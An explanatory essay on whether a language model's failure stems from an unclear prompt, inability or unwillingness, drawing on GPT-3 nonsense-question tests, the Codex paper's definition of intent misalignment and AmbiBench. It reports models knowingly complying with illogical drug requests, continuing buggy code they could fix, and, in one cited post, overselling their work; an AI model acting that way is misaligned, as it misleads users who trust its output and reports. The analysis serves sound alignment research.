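# Few-shot examples as task specification: when a language model's failure comes from an unclear prompt

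## What are the three explanations of a failure that a better prompt removes?

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces more text. The same model may fail a task with one prompt and succeed when the user adds a sentence of instruction or a few worked examples. A worked example, which pairs an input with the right output, is called a demonstration or "few-shot example". A prompt with no demonstrations is a zero-shot prompt.

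When a new prompt turns a failure into a success, the earlier failure has three possible explanations. The model may have lacked information about what the user wanted. It may have lacked the ability to do the task unaided, and the new prompt supplied part of the solution. Or it may have had both the information and the ability but done something else.

How a model responds to a question depends partly on how it was trained. Developers first train it on a very large body of text to produce a base model, which only predicts what text comes next. A base model has not been trained to treat a question as a request, so it may continue a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual later stages: training on examples of followed instructions, then on human feedback, and more recently on problems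 whose answers a program can check. Models trained this way are called instruction-tuned, and they include the chat assistants most people use.

### The GPT-3 nonsense questions

In July 2020, only a limited group of testers had access to OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model. One of them, the software engineer Kevin Lacker (2020), tested how human its answers were in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. He opened every session with the few-shot prompt that OpenAI suggested for questions and answers, and this was the prompt that failed. It contained five ordinary factual questions, each followed by a correct answer in a full sentence.

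GPT-3 did well on Lacker's questions about giraffes' eyes and obscure presidents. Then he asked it nonsense questions, and it answered that the sun has one eye, that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and that there are three bonks in a quoit. When he asked whether it understood these questions, it replied that it did. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 "doesn't quite know how to say" that a question is nonsense.

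Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied on Twitter with a different prompt, whose wording Arram Sabeti (2020) gives in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. The prompt introduced a conversation between a human and a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and Cammarata added two nonsense questions as demonstrations. With this prompt, GPT-3 flagged nonsense. Lacker linked to the result in his own post and pointed out that the default prompt had contained no nonsense questions.

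Sabeti suspected the result was luck, so he ran a longer test. His prompt had thirteen demonstrations, five of them nonsense, and he set GPT-3 to choose the most probable next word every time. It flagged 14 of 15 new nonsense questions; the one it missed asked for the volume of a square. It accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions. Of the seven it wrongly rejected, five could not have been answered from general knowledge, such as one asking for Larry Page's email password.

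Only the text before the question had changed; GPT-3 had not been retrained. Researchers use the term "in-context learning" when demonstrations in a prompt change a model's answers without changing its weights (the numbers set during training).

### Three readings of one failure

**The prompt may be missing information.** All five of Lacker's demonstrations were sensible questions with direct answers. They fit the task he had in mind, which was to answer sensible questions and object to the rest, but they fit equally well a task in which every question, sensible or not, gets a straight answer. A base model predicts how a document would probably continue, and a list of quiz questions with straight answers probably continues with another straight answer. Cammarata described GPT-3 as "not trying to be right" and only completing what the AI in the text would do.

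Someone given Lacker's list and asked to write its next line might well play along with the idea that the sun has eyes, even though they would object if they heard it out of the blue. GPT-3's task was closer to writing the next line, which weakens the objection that people don't need to be told.

The argument came back in 2022, when Douglas Hofstadter published a similar set of questions. In the discussion under *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter noted that one false answer can lead to more, because it becomes another example in the transcript of how this AI replies. For example, Lacker asked his question about the sun shortly after GPT-3 had said that his foot has two eyes.

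**Inability.** Perhaps GPT-3 could not tell sense from nonsense, and the new prompt made the task easier as well as clearer. Another commenter in the same discussion argued this using probabilities. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, say one in 10,000. Announcing that some of the coming questions are nonsense might raise the starting probability to one in three. Both figures are guesses. By Bayes' rule, a reader who starts from one in 10,000 and wants to be 80% sure that a question is nonsense needs evidence that is about 40,000 times more likely to appear in a nonsense question than in a sensible one. A reader who starts from one in three needs a factor of only 8. Crude cues, such as two words from unrelated fields in one sentence, can supply a factor of 8, but a factor of 40,000 might require real understanding.

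The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating the familiar from the unusual. He wrote an instruction with three permitted replies (the answer, "I don't know", or "yo be real" for pure nonsense) and gave one demonstration of each. GPT-3 still rejected two odd but meaningful questions as nonsense: whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. When asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the Iliad, it replied that it didn't know. Davis judged its sorting better than chance on a very small sample, but "certainly not reliable".

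This is decent evidence of a weak ability, though less decisive than it looks. A third commenter on LessWrong reran someone else's questions, having GPT-3 generate twenty candidates for each answer and keep the best-scoring one, and the replies improved a good deal. Sabeti had already pointed out that one success proves GPT-3 can do something, while a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt. GPT-3 probably had an inconsistent ability to spot nonsense that Lacker's prompt gave it no occasion to use.

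**Unwillingness** means that the model has the information and the ability but does something else, which is roughly how OpenAI's 2021 paper on its code-writing model Codex defined misalignment. "Unwillingness" here describes only behaviour, not inner experience. Arguably, it fits GPT-3 by construction, because training rewarded likely text rather than true text, so the model would tend to produce a false reply if it was likelier than the true one. With Cammarata's prompt and the question about bonks, GPT-3 gave "yo" a probability of about 36% as the next piece of text. The next most likely option, at 17.5%, led to the claim that a quoit has two bonks.

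But unwillingness also requires that GPT-3 could tell what Lacker wanted, and his five demonstrations did not make that clear. In a convincing case, someone would have plainly asked for objections to nonsense, and GPT-3 would have made up an answer to nonsense it could recognise. The July 2020 posts contain no clear case of this, and unwillingness has the least support of the three explanations in this episode.

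This explanation has more support in later work on instruction-tuned models. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models to write, for example, why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. These are two names for one drug, and the team's earlier tests had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly. GPT-4o nevertheless complied with all 50 requests. When the prompt included permission to refuse, the model rejected 31 of the 50. When the prompt also included a cue to recall facts about the drugs, the model rejected 47 and gave the right reason.

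The explanations overlap in that result, and a single failure rate can easily include all three. GPT-4o had the relevant fact, which points to unwillingness. But permission alone changed most of its answers, so the failure may have been partly because nothing in the original prompt marked refusal as acceptable. Llama3-8B, a much smaller model, also began to refuse with both additions, but in 33 of 50 cases it refused without giving the correct reason, which looks more like inability.

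### An unclear task and an unclear input

"Missing information" covers two situations. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, define task ambiguity as the situation in which more than one task is consistent with the instructions or examples. Suppose a prompt gives the sentence "The duck is in the canyon" the label X. X might mark sentences about animals or sentences set outdoors, and the label alone cannot settle which. (Their benchmark, AmbiBench, consists of such cases.)

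They contrast this with a clear task that has an ambiguous input. For example, a model may have to work out whose phone it is in "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". The sentence doesn't contain the answer, and rewording the instruction won't supply it.

Kirichenko and colleagues similarly distinguish underspecified intent, where it is unclear what the user meant, from underspecified context, where the facts of the case are incomplete. In one of their examples, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. The owner's aim is obvious, but the dose depends on the weight, which only the owner can supply.

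Sabeti's test ran into task ambiguity twice. GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense. Sabeti noticed that both "How" questions in his demonstrations were nonsense, so the examples also fit a rule that all such questions are. He added two sensible ones and the error disappeared. His unanswerable questions are a harder case. His prompt allowed an answer or "yo be real", and it did not cover sensible questions that nobody could answer. "Yo be real" is a defensible reply to "What have I got in my pocket?", so Sabeti's count of errors is a little harsh. Davis closed this gap by permitting a third reply.

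The pocket question also shows how an unclear input can create an unclear task. When the input lacks the facts needed to answer, the model has to guess, ask or decline, and the user may not have said which. Ambiguity does not always make a model's answers inconsistent. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports an experiment in which each model wrote ten programs per task from descriptions that left something out. Depending on the model and benchmark, all ten programs behaved identically on between 50% and 73% of the tasks, so a user comparing them would have seen no sign that anything was missing.

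### What each explanation calls for

If a model fails because the user left something out, the remedy is a better prompt, which takes a few minutes to write. This remedy has limits. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) covers 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. Models often met requirements that the prompt left out, but not consistently. Spelling out every requirement in the prompt made performance worse, because the models of the time handled long, complicated instructions badly.

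Fixing inability takes a more able model or training that adds the missing skill, while fixing unwillingness takes training that changes how the model uses the abilities it has. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 300 illogical drug requests paired with clear refusals. The trained model rejected 100 of 100 such requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training set, up from 12 before training, and gave the correct reason for 79.

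Researchers disagree about why models fail, and a wrong diagnosis leads to work on the wrong fix. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2025 and before on questions that have no definite answer. Larger models were hardly better than small ones at declining to answer, and a carefully written system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) helped but did not solve the problem. They attribute the failure to a "fundamental inability to reason about uncertainty". *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) presents evidence for nearly the opposite view, that models trained to reason at length register internally that a problem is unsolvable but then fail to say so. Some of Kirichenko and colleagues' results fit that view better than their own, since the reasoning models they tested often expressed doubt in their working and then gave a firm final answer.

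BullshitBench, a successor to Lacker's questions, is a set of 100 nonsense questions that use real professional vocabulary. Arena (2026) reports results for 88 model configurations, the newest from early 2026. The share of questions that drew clear pushback ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model got the same questions, so a difference in the information supplied cannot explain the spread. Size explains only some of it, since DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, clearly pushed back on 13% of the questions, while the smaller Qwen 3.5 did so on 78%. Arena attributes the gap mainly to training, which seems right, although training could have improved either the ability to spot nonsense or the readiness to object to it.

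The scores can't separate those two explanations, because they measure the quality of the reply and not whether the model noticed the problem. An unsigned critique, *BullshitBench v2* (2026), searched the failing answers for explicit signs of recognition and found them in about 6%. In one of these, Gemini 2.0 Flash noted that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, then built a scoring method for it.

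## Does a gain from a better prompt show that the model had been unwilling?

Suppose a user pastes a list of people's full names into a chatbot and writes "Sort these names alphabetically". The chatbot sorts them by first name. The user wanted them sorted by surname, so they try again, adding either "by surname" or a short example list in surname order, and this time the chatbot sorts the names correctly.

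With a better prompt, the same model produced the right list a minute later. Its weights hadn't changed, so it already had the ability. This doesn't show that it was unwilling the first time, because the original prompt may not have made the task clear.

In this case, we can correctly infer from the second answer that the model already had the ability. But we can't infer from ability alone that it was unwilling, because it must also have had the information it needed, and the argument leaves out this condition. The omission is easy to see with a list of names, but harder to notice when the failure is a buggy program or a false medical claim and the investigator already suspects that the model can do better.

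### The Codex definitions

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tried to define this kind of failure precisely enough to measure it. They studied Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. An appendix defines both ability and misalignment.

They define a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity to do it, even a latent capacity that its ordinary answers don't show. Researchers can establish this by getting the model to do the task through prompt engineering (rewording the prompt or adding to it), fine-tuning (further training) on far less data than the original training used, or "model surgery" on the model's internals. They can also show that the model is capable of a harder task that requires the first one. For example, a model that can add three-digit numbers can presumably add single digits.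 This inference assumes that the model uses the easier skill to do the harder task, but it may have a method that doesn't.

Getting a model to do a task shows that it was already capable only if the technique draws out an existing ability rather than adding a new one. Otherwise, any model that can copy text would count as capable of anything, because the prompt could contain the answer. The example of the list of names meets this condition because "by surname" contains no part of the sorted list. The condition is harder to apply when a prompt makes a model write out its reasoning, since the extra text may itself help the model reach the answer.

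The definition of misalignment builds on this. Suppose a model outputs B when the user would have preferred A. Chen, Tworek and colleagues call the model "intent misaligned" if two clauses both hold:

- (a) the model is capable of outputting A instead, and
- (b) the model is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

They offer these as sufficient conditions, so a model that doesn't meet them may still be misaligned. They write that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of alignment yet, and they acknowledge in a footnote that their definition has problems they don't have room to discuss. One is that users seldom want only one thing. Someone who prefers correct code to buggy code may also want it short and readable, and a model that gives up a little of one for another hasn't obviously failed to help.

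### Why the argument needs clause (b)

The argument about the list of names is incomplete because it uses clause (a) without clause (b). If clause (a) were enough, every prompt change that improved an answer would prove that the model had been misaligned before.

To see why that is absurd, suppose two users send the same list with the same request, but one wants it sorted by surname and the other by first name. If the model sorts by surname with probability *q*, and by first name otherwise, it fails the first user with probability 1 − *q* and the second with probability *q*. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever *q* is, so a model that can produce both orders will count as misaligned towards at least one of them, however its developers train it.

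A less able model that could sort only by first name would not count as misaligned. It would satisfy the user who wanted first names, and it could not produce the list the other user wanted. Teaching it to sort by surname would therefore make it misaligned, even if it kept giving both users the same answer as before.

The same arithmetic puts a floor under the failure rate. If 70% of users want surnames, a model that always sorts by surname fails the other 30%. No increase in its willingness to help can lower that figure as long as it has to pick one order. (It could ask, or return both lists, but whether it ought to is a separate matter.)

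### Two readings of "capable of distinguishing"

Clause (b) can block this result, but only on one reading of it.

On the first reading, the clause concerns the model's general ability to tell the two wishes apart when users state them. Almost any current chatbot can do this, since it will sort by surname or by first name, whichever the user asks for. So the clause holds for the original request too, even though nothing in that request indicated which order the user wanted, and the chatbot counts as misaligned.

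On this reading, clause (b) adds hardly anything to clause (a) in the cases that matter. If a better prompt succeeds because it states what the user wants, its success shows that the model can produce A, which satisfies clause (a). It also shows that the model responds to the wish once someone states it, which is most of what clause (b) would require. One observation would then establish nearly everything the two clauses require, and the tempting argument would succeed almost every time.

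On the second reading, the clause concerns an **ability given this prompt**, meaning whether the model could have used the text it had and its knowledge of the world to work out that this user wanted surnames. With only a bare list and a bare request, neither the model nor anyone else could have done so. Clause (b) therefore fails, and this is the only reading on which the conditions don't show that the chatbot was misaligned.

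The excuse doesn't cover every unstated wish. If the request were "Sort these names for the bibliography", the user still wouldn't have mentioned surnames, but bibliographies are normally sorted by surname, and a large model has been trained on many of them. If the model can apply that knowledge here but sorts by first name anyway, clause (b) holds on both readings.

Philosophers similarly distinguish general abilities, which a person has across a wide range of circumstances, from specific abilities, which depend on the circumstances of the moment. A pianist without a piano has the general ability to play but not the specific one, so nobody would say she is refusing to play.

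It is unclear which reading Chen, Tworek and colleagues had in mind. Their experiment put buggy code before a programming task, and some prompts also told Codex to write correct code. They inferred clause (b) from an untested assumption that Codex could easily be fine-tuned to detect such an instruction when it appears, which is a general ability. But the prompts that included the instruction stated what the user wanted, so the two readings differ little in those cases.

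Another passage supports the narrower reading. They consider whether the buggy code was so unfamiliar that it degraded Codex's output. In that case, they write, Codex would not be capable of good code after such a prompt. (They thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code.) They are therefore judging the ability in clause (a), writing good code, relative to the prompt. It would be odd not to judge the ability to recognise what the user wants in the same way.

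The narrower reading is also harder to test. A single request can't establish it, because a model that guesses between two options will be right about half the time. A researcher would have to collect many requests from users whose wishes are known from another source, then check whether the model can predict those wishes from the prompts better than chance.

### Trying to help and getting it wrong

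Chen, Tworek and colleagues wanted a way to measure intent alignment, an idea that comes partly from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described it as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do".

On Christiano's 2018 account, alignment concerns an assistant's motives, not their knowledge or skill. An assistant trying as hard as possible to help may still misunderstand an instruction. In Christiano's example, an assistant believes that their employer likes apples and goes to buy some, but the employer prefers oranges. The assistant still counts as aligned because they were trying to get what the employer wanted. Telling them about the oranges makes them better at the job but not more aligned.

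A model that sorts by first name as its best guess at an unclear request is in much the same position, and adding "by surname" to the prompt is like giving the news about the oranges. The general reading of clause (b) would count that model as misaligned, which conflicts with the idea the definition was supposed to capture. This is a good reason to prefer the narrower reading.

Christiano's account is hard to use in practice because nobody can directly observe a model's motives. Christiano acknowledged that it was unclear how to apply words like "intention" to an AI system. Chen, Tworek and colleagues made the same point about language models, and they used abilities and outputs instead of motives.

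The substitution is not exact, even on the narrower reading. A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so it will occasionally make a mistake on a task that it can do and has understood. Both clauses may hold for such a mistake, but a person who was trying to help could make it too. A failure that recurs across many attempts is therefore much better evidence of unwillingness than a single bad answer.

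Some researchers use "alignment" in a sense that doesn't depend on what the model is trying to do. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three concepts that go by the name. Under the one they call "task reliability", a system is misaligned to the extent that its output falls short of the most competent output possible. The first-name list is misaligned in this sense, whatever caused it. A better prompt that fixes the list therefore reveals misalignment, but only in the sense that a better answer was possible. Concluding from this that the model was unwilling would rely on a different meaning of "misalignment".

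### The competent reader

Applying the narrower reading requires a way to decide whether a prompt left out needed information without relying on the model's own performance. Beth Barnes, a co-author of the Codex paper, offered a useful starting point in *Call for research on evaluating alignment (funding + advice available)*. Barnes suggested that a model is obviously misaligned if its performance improves significantly with prompt engineering that gives no more information about the task, meaning that the change wouldn't help a human do better. Barnes's example is rephrasing a question as text to complete.

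A **competent reader** is an imagined reader who is able and willing to do every task the prompt might mean, and who can therefore fail only for lack of information. An actual human might also fail for lack of skill or interest. If a change to the prompt alters the competent reader's answer, it is a clarification, because it has supplied information about which task the user wants. If the reader would answer both prompts the same way, a model's gain must come from something else.

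A vague prompt leaves the competent reader undecided, so "what the reader would answer" has to mean how often the reader would give each answer. Asked to "Sort these names alphabetically", the reader might, in made-up figures, choose surnames 60% of the time and first names 40%. Adding "by surname" would bring the split close to 100 and 0. Surname order was already the likelier answer, but the added words still count as a clarification because they removed a real chance of the other answer. Adding "take your time and be careful" would not change the split. If a model sorts better after that addition, it had not lacked information about the task.

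Cammarata's prompt for GPT-3 plainly clarified the task. It included examples of nonsense questions answered with "yo be real", and a reader who had seen them would stop answering Lacker's nonsense questions as if they made sense.

The drug requests that Chen, Gao and colleagues sent to GPT-4o are harder to classify. GPT-4o refused many more of them once it had permission to refuse. A pharmacist would probably object to comparing acetaminophen with Tylenol even without permission. If so, the permission didn't clarify the request, and GPT-4o's earlier compliance looks like unwillingness to object. But a reader who took the request for an exercise in persuasive writing might have complied, and the permission would have told that reader something new. The criterion doesn't settle this, but it does show that the disagreement is about how a well-informed person would have understood the original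 request.

When a better prompt clarifies the task, the gain is not evidence that the model had been unwilling, since a perfectly willing reader would have gained too. Nor does it prove that the model was willing. The model may have been both short of information and unwilling, and the new words may have helped for some reason unrelated to their meaning. A gain from a change that doesn't clarify the task is more informative, because only inability and unwillingness remain as explanations.

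Sometimes a model can't tell what the user wants even though a competent reader could. A small model might not know that bibliographies are ordered by surname, or might fail to think of it. Clause (b) is then not met on the narrower reading, so the conditions don't show unwillingness, but the prompt wasn't at fault either. The failure is a case of inability, because the model lacks the skill of working out what people mean.

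Users of current models distinguish between these failings. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), a researcher finds OpenAI's current Codex less prone than Anthropic's models to overselling its work, but also less competent at tasks that are loosely specified or hard to check. This Codex is a later product with the same name as the 2021 model.

Researchers who rely on an imagined reader may misjudge how real people would respond to a prompt. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) tests an assumption from earlier work that people would do badly if given irrelevant instructions. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One irrelevant prompt placed a remark about overboiling bonito flakes between the two sentences and never mentioned the task. People still did the task well, presumably because two related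 sentences were enough of a hint. When the instructions described a different task, such as judging whether a sentence was positive in tone, people followed them but the models did not.

Someone who relied on imagination to judge the bonito prompt would have called it hopelessly unclear and excused any failure on it. By contrast, people understood and followed the misleading instructions, so missing information is a poor explanation of why the models behaved differently.

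### Blaming the prompt afterwards

A critic may object that an unclear prompt can be blamed for any failure, because someone can later find words that would have prevented the failure and then say that the prompt was unclear without them. No result could count against the claim if every failure with the old prompt and every success with the new one is taken as evidence that the old prompt was unclear.

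The critic is right about claims that rest only on hindsight. A claim that a prompt was unclear needs evidence other than the model's failure. The simplest test is to give the original prompt to people who have seen neither the model's answer nor the improved prompt. If 19 out of 20 of them sort the list by surname, the request was clear enough, and the model's failure has some other cause. If they split 11 to 9 between two ways of sorting it, the request was unclear, and would have been even if the model had guessed right.

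The claim can also be tested. If the model lacked information, other wordings that carry the same information should help about as much, and asking for first-name order should bring it back. If only one exact phrase works, or if an irrelevant phrase works just as well, missing information was probably not the problem.

The argument for unwillingness is open to the same complaint, because if someone infers from every successful prompt that the model had been unwilling, no successful prompt could count against their view.

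### Whether a base model can be unwilling

Another objection is to the word "unwilling." A base model that gives a likely continuation has done what its developers trained it to do, so it seems odd to say that it withheld anything.

In his Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah of DeepMind praised the Codex experiment for showing a model that seemed to "know" how to do what the user wanted without being "motivated" to do it. A commenter, Adam, replied that GPT-3 works less like an agent with goals than like a simulator of whatever processes produce language. "For a simulator-like model, this is not misalignment, this is intended behavior", Adam wrote. Adam also expected that any human would follow buggy code with more buggy code if they understood that the task was to supply the most probable continuation.

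Shah answered that calling a model unmotivated to help doesn't imply that it has some other goal, just as people say Google Maps knows about traffic without thinking it is an agent. Shah also thought it didn't matter what developers had trained the model for if it didn't solve the user's problem. Many AI systems have earned a high reward in ways nobody intended, and researchers call them misaligned even though they did what their training rewarded. Later in the same Alignment Newsletter discussion, after reading the Codex appendix, Adam agreed that "misalignment" was the right term. Adam had no objection to the appendix's wording because it explains "capable" in terms of prompts and outputs.

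Shah's reply answers the complaint about goals, but not the whole objection. People who call a base model misaligned in this sense are describing a mismatch between what its developers trained it to do and what its users want. Chen, Tworek and colleagues make a similar point about Codex, which they think is better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to be helpful. They expect it to follow insecure code with more insecure code, even if it could write secure code.

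The mismatch between predicting likely text and doing what the user wants is already clear from how developers train a base model, so a gain from a better prompt adds very little evidence for it. The mismatch is also there when the model succeeds. A base model gives a correct answer because that answer was a likely continuation, not because the user wanted it. Calling a failure unwilling therefore explains little about it. It is more useful to ask what kind of text the prompt made likely.

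The objection is much weaker for instruction-tuned models. Their training doesn't reveal what a user leaves unstated, so the unclear prompt still explains the chatbot's failure with the list of names. But developers trained these models to carry out requests. If a user clearly asks for something that the model can recognise and do, and the model repeatedly does something else, we can't rule out unwillingness by saying that the model was only continuing the text.

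## How do examples tell a model which task is meant?

A user who wants names sorted by surname can show the chatbot a short sorted list instead of writing "by surname". This helps only if sorting by first name would give a different order. "Amy Adams, Bob Brown, Cara Cole" is in order by both surname and first name, so it doesn't make the request any clearer. "Bob Adams, Zoe Brown, Amy Cole" is in order only by surname, so a competent reader can tell which sort the user wants.

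A reader can treat any demonstration this way, starting with the tasks the user might mean and dropping those that would have given a different answer. Most readers also find some tasks likelier than others before they see any examples. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(task | examples) = P(examples | task) × P(task) ÷ P(examples)

P(task) is the prior, the probability the reader gives a task before seeing the examples. P(examples | task) is the likelihood, how probable these examples would be if that were the task. For a reader who trusts the labels, the likelihood is zero for any task the examples contradict. P(examples) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all candidate tasks, and dividing by it makes the final probabilities add up to 1.

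An example that fits two tasks equally well does not change the odds between them. A list that puts Amy Adams before Brian Brown could be sorted by first name or by surname, and fifty lists like it would be no better than one at showing which is meant.

### How fast examples settle a task

Suppose a user labels sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon" with X or Y. The reader knows that the label depends on either the subject (animal or human) or the place (outdoors or indoors), but not which one matters or what each letter means. This leaves four possible rules, in which X marks animals, humans, outdoor places or indoor places. Suppose also that the subject and place vary independently, with each option equally likely.

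If the duck sentence gets an X, the reader can rule out "X marks humans" and "X marks indoor places". Any first sentence leaves one rule for each feature in this way, so a single example can never settle which feature matters. A later example settles it if it shows an animal indoors or a human outdoors, because the two remaining rules then predict different labels. Such examples come up half the time, so the chance that both features still fit after *k* examples (with *k* at least 1) is (1/2)^(*k*−1).

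| Examples seen | Chance that both features still fit | Best possible accuracy on the next sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 98.4% |

Accuracy is higher than you might expect from the middle column because a reader who can't decide between the two remaining rules is still right whenever both give the same answer for the next sentence. When they give different answers, a guess is right half the time.

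Five examples narrow down the task considerably here because only two features could matter. With a thousand features that might determine the label, all varying independently, about one wrong feature would still fit by chance after eleven examples. Real sentences have at least that many features if we count things like the number of letters. People can still work out the task because they give most of these features a very low prior.

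The choice of examples can also be evidence. All five demonstrations in Lacker's GPT-3 prompt were sensible questions. If his task had been one where half the questions were nonsense, five questions drawn at random would all be sensible only once in 32 times. A reader who expected demonstrations to be typical of the task would have taken his list as evidence that no nonsense was coming. (If only one question in 20 were nonsense, the figure would be 77%, and the list would hardly be evidence at all.)

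### Do language models do anything like this?

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that ordinary training could give a language model something like a list of candidate tasks and their priors, even though nobody supplies one. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them as the first to interpret in-context learning this way.

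Xie and colleagues start from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model that can tell it is partway through a biography will predict the next word better. They call this hidden property of a document its concept. A model trained to predict text has to infer the concept from the words so far, and it can do the same with a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word. Without the first two sentences, "a physicist" would be just as natural.

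In their account, a model that had fitted its training text perfectly would weigh up all the concepts at once:

P(output | prompt) = the sum, over all concepts, of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Bayes' rule gives the last factor. As demonstrations accumulate, one concept gets nearly all the weight and so determines the answer, even though the model never has to select one.

However, prompts don't look much like training documents. For example, a biography of Einstein wouldn't go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still succeeds with enough examples if each one provides more information about the concept than these abrupt jumps obscure. The weight of every wrong concept then shrinks exponentially relative to the right one as examples are added.

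Their proof applies to text from a simple kind of random process and assumes the training text included the right concept. To test the idea, they generated an artificial language with five concepts and trained small models on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Examples didn't help when the training text had only one concept or random transitions between words. They also didn't help with concepts missing from the training text, so these small models were selecting a known task rather than learning a new one.

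Even these models only approximated Bayes' rule. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, but applying the rule to independent examples would give the same answer in any order.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, claim to have falsified the Bayesian hypothesis. Their test uses the martingale property. Suppose a reader thinks the next label has a 60% chance of being X. The reader then imagines that label, drawing it from their own beliefs, and predicts the one after it. Averaged over all the labels they might imagine, the new prediction should still be 60%, because imagined data add no information. Falck and colleagues report that language models violate this property, and that their uncertainty doesn't change with more data as it would in Bayesian learning.

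This is a good argument against treating in-context learning as exact Bayesian inference, but it counts much less against the weaker claim that demonstrations shift a model towards tasks that fit them. Researchers still build on that weaker claim. For example, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) develops a Bayesian account for large models in practical use. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a proof, for an idealised model, that adding context cannot increase task ambiguity on average. A single example can still increase it, because a reader who was nearly sure of one task may become undecided after seeing an example that points to another.

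### AmbiBench

Tamkin and colleagues designed AmbiBench to measure how well models and people identify a task. Each sentence has two features that might determine its label, so a model can't do well just by copying the format and using the permitted letters. Experiments with random labels suggest that models sometimes learn mostly the format and the permitted labels from demonstrations.

The benchmark has six tasks in three pairs:

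- whether the subject is human or animal, paired with whether the place is indoors or outdoors
- whether a leader is religious or secular, paired with whether the pronoun is "he" or "she"
- whether the subject is a proper noun, paired with whether the sentence contains a negation

In the first experiment, each prompt had two labelled examples that didn't show whether the label depended on the subject or the place. For instance, a sentence about a hawk in a canyon might be labelled X and one about a director in a museum Y. A third sentence then separated the two features. If it was about a hiker in a meadow, it should get Y if the subject matters and X if the place does. Half of the prompts had an instruction that named the feature, and the other half had the same instruction with "category withheld" in place of the feature. Each model saw 720 prompts of each kind. People saw the same text,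 one prompt each.

With the redacted instruction, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as they should when the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Some base models did worse because they produced letters other than X and Y. Oddly, people were right every time when the intended feature was negation, presumably because they found it so noticeable that they assumed it was the point. The same assumption would have made them wrong every time on similar sentences where the proper noun was the intended feature.

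With the informative instruction, people were perfect on five of the six tasks, although only 33 people took this version. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, its largest models trained with human feedback, came close to the human score. All the other models did relatively poorly, including smaller models trained with human feedback and two base models with more than 170 billion parameters, OpenAI's davinci and AI21's Jurassic-1 Jumbo. The instruction stated the task, so missing information can't explain why these models failed.

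In the second experiment, the instruction stayed redacted while the number of examples grew from zero to twenty. The 96 human participants labelled each sentence, then saw the right answer before moving to the next. Models again got 720 prompts, each with 20 examples.

Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 beat the human participants, which surprised Tamkin and colleagues. The participants did about as well as Jurassic-1 Jumbo and curie, a base model with 6.7 billion parameters. Curie also beat davinci, which is 26 times larger, so scale alone was not enough. Training with human feedback made a model of curie's size worse but one of davinci's size much better.

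All of the models fell well short of an ideal Bayesian learner, which Tamkin and colleagues define as one that guesses at random until the examples settle the feature and makes no errors after that. This standard is too low in one respect, since the table above shows that 75% accuracy is possible after one example, when their ideal learner would still be at 50%. It is also very demanding, because the ideal learner starts with only two possible features, while the human participants had to work out from sentences about deacons and film studios which features might matter. Some participants may also have been tired or distracted by the end, and Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the models' results "superhuman".

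By the twentieth sentence, the chance that both features still fit is about one in 260,000. If a base model still makes mistakes at that point, it isn't because the prompt left the task open. The format wasn't the problem either, since every model was answering with X or Y by then.

Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the human feedback data had included ambiguous instructions followed by examples, which would have given the models practice at resolving ambiguity. To test this, they fine-tuned davinci on 272 examples from four of the tasks and tested it on the remaining pair, repeating this for each pair. The fine-tuned models performed as well as text-davinci-002, and seemed to do better over the first eight examples.

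A control group of models had the same amount of fine-tuning on the same kinds of sentences, but only one feature varied in each prompt. These models didn't improve at all, so the ambiguity made the difference, not familiarity with the format or vocabulary.

Davinci needed so little extra training that it probably already had most of the ability, by the Codex paper's definition. I am less sure how far the new skill extends.

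The held-out tasks still had two competing features and the same layout as the tasks used for fine-tuning.

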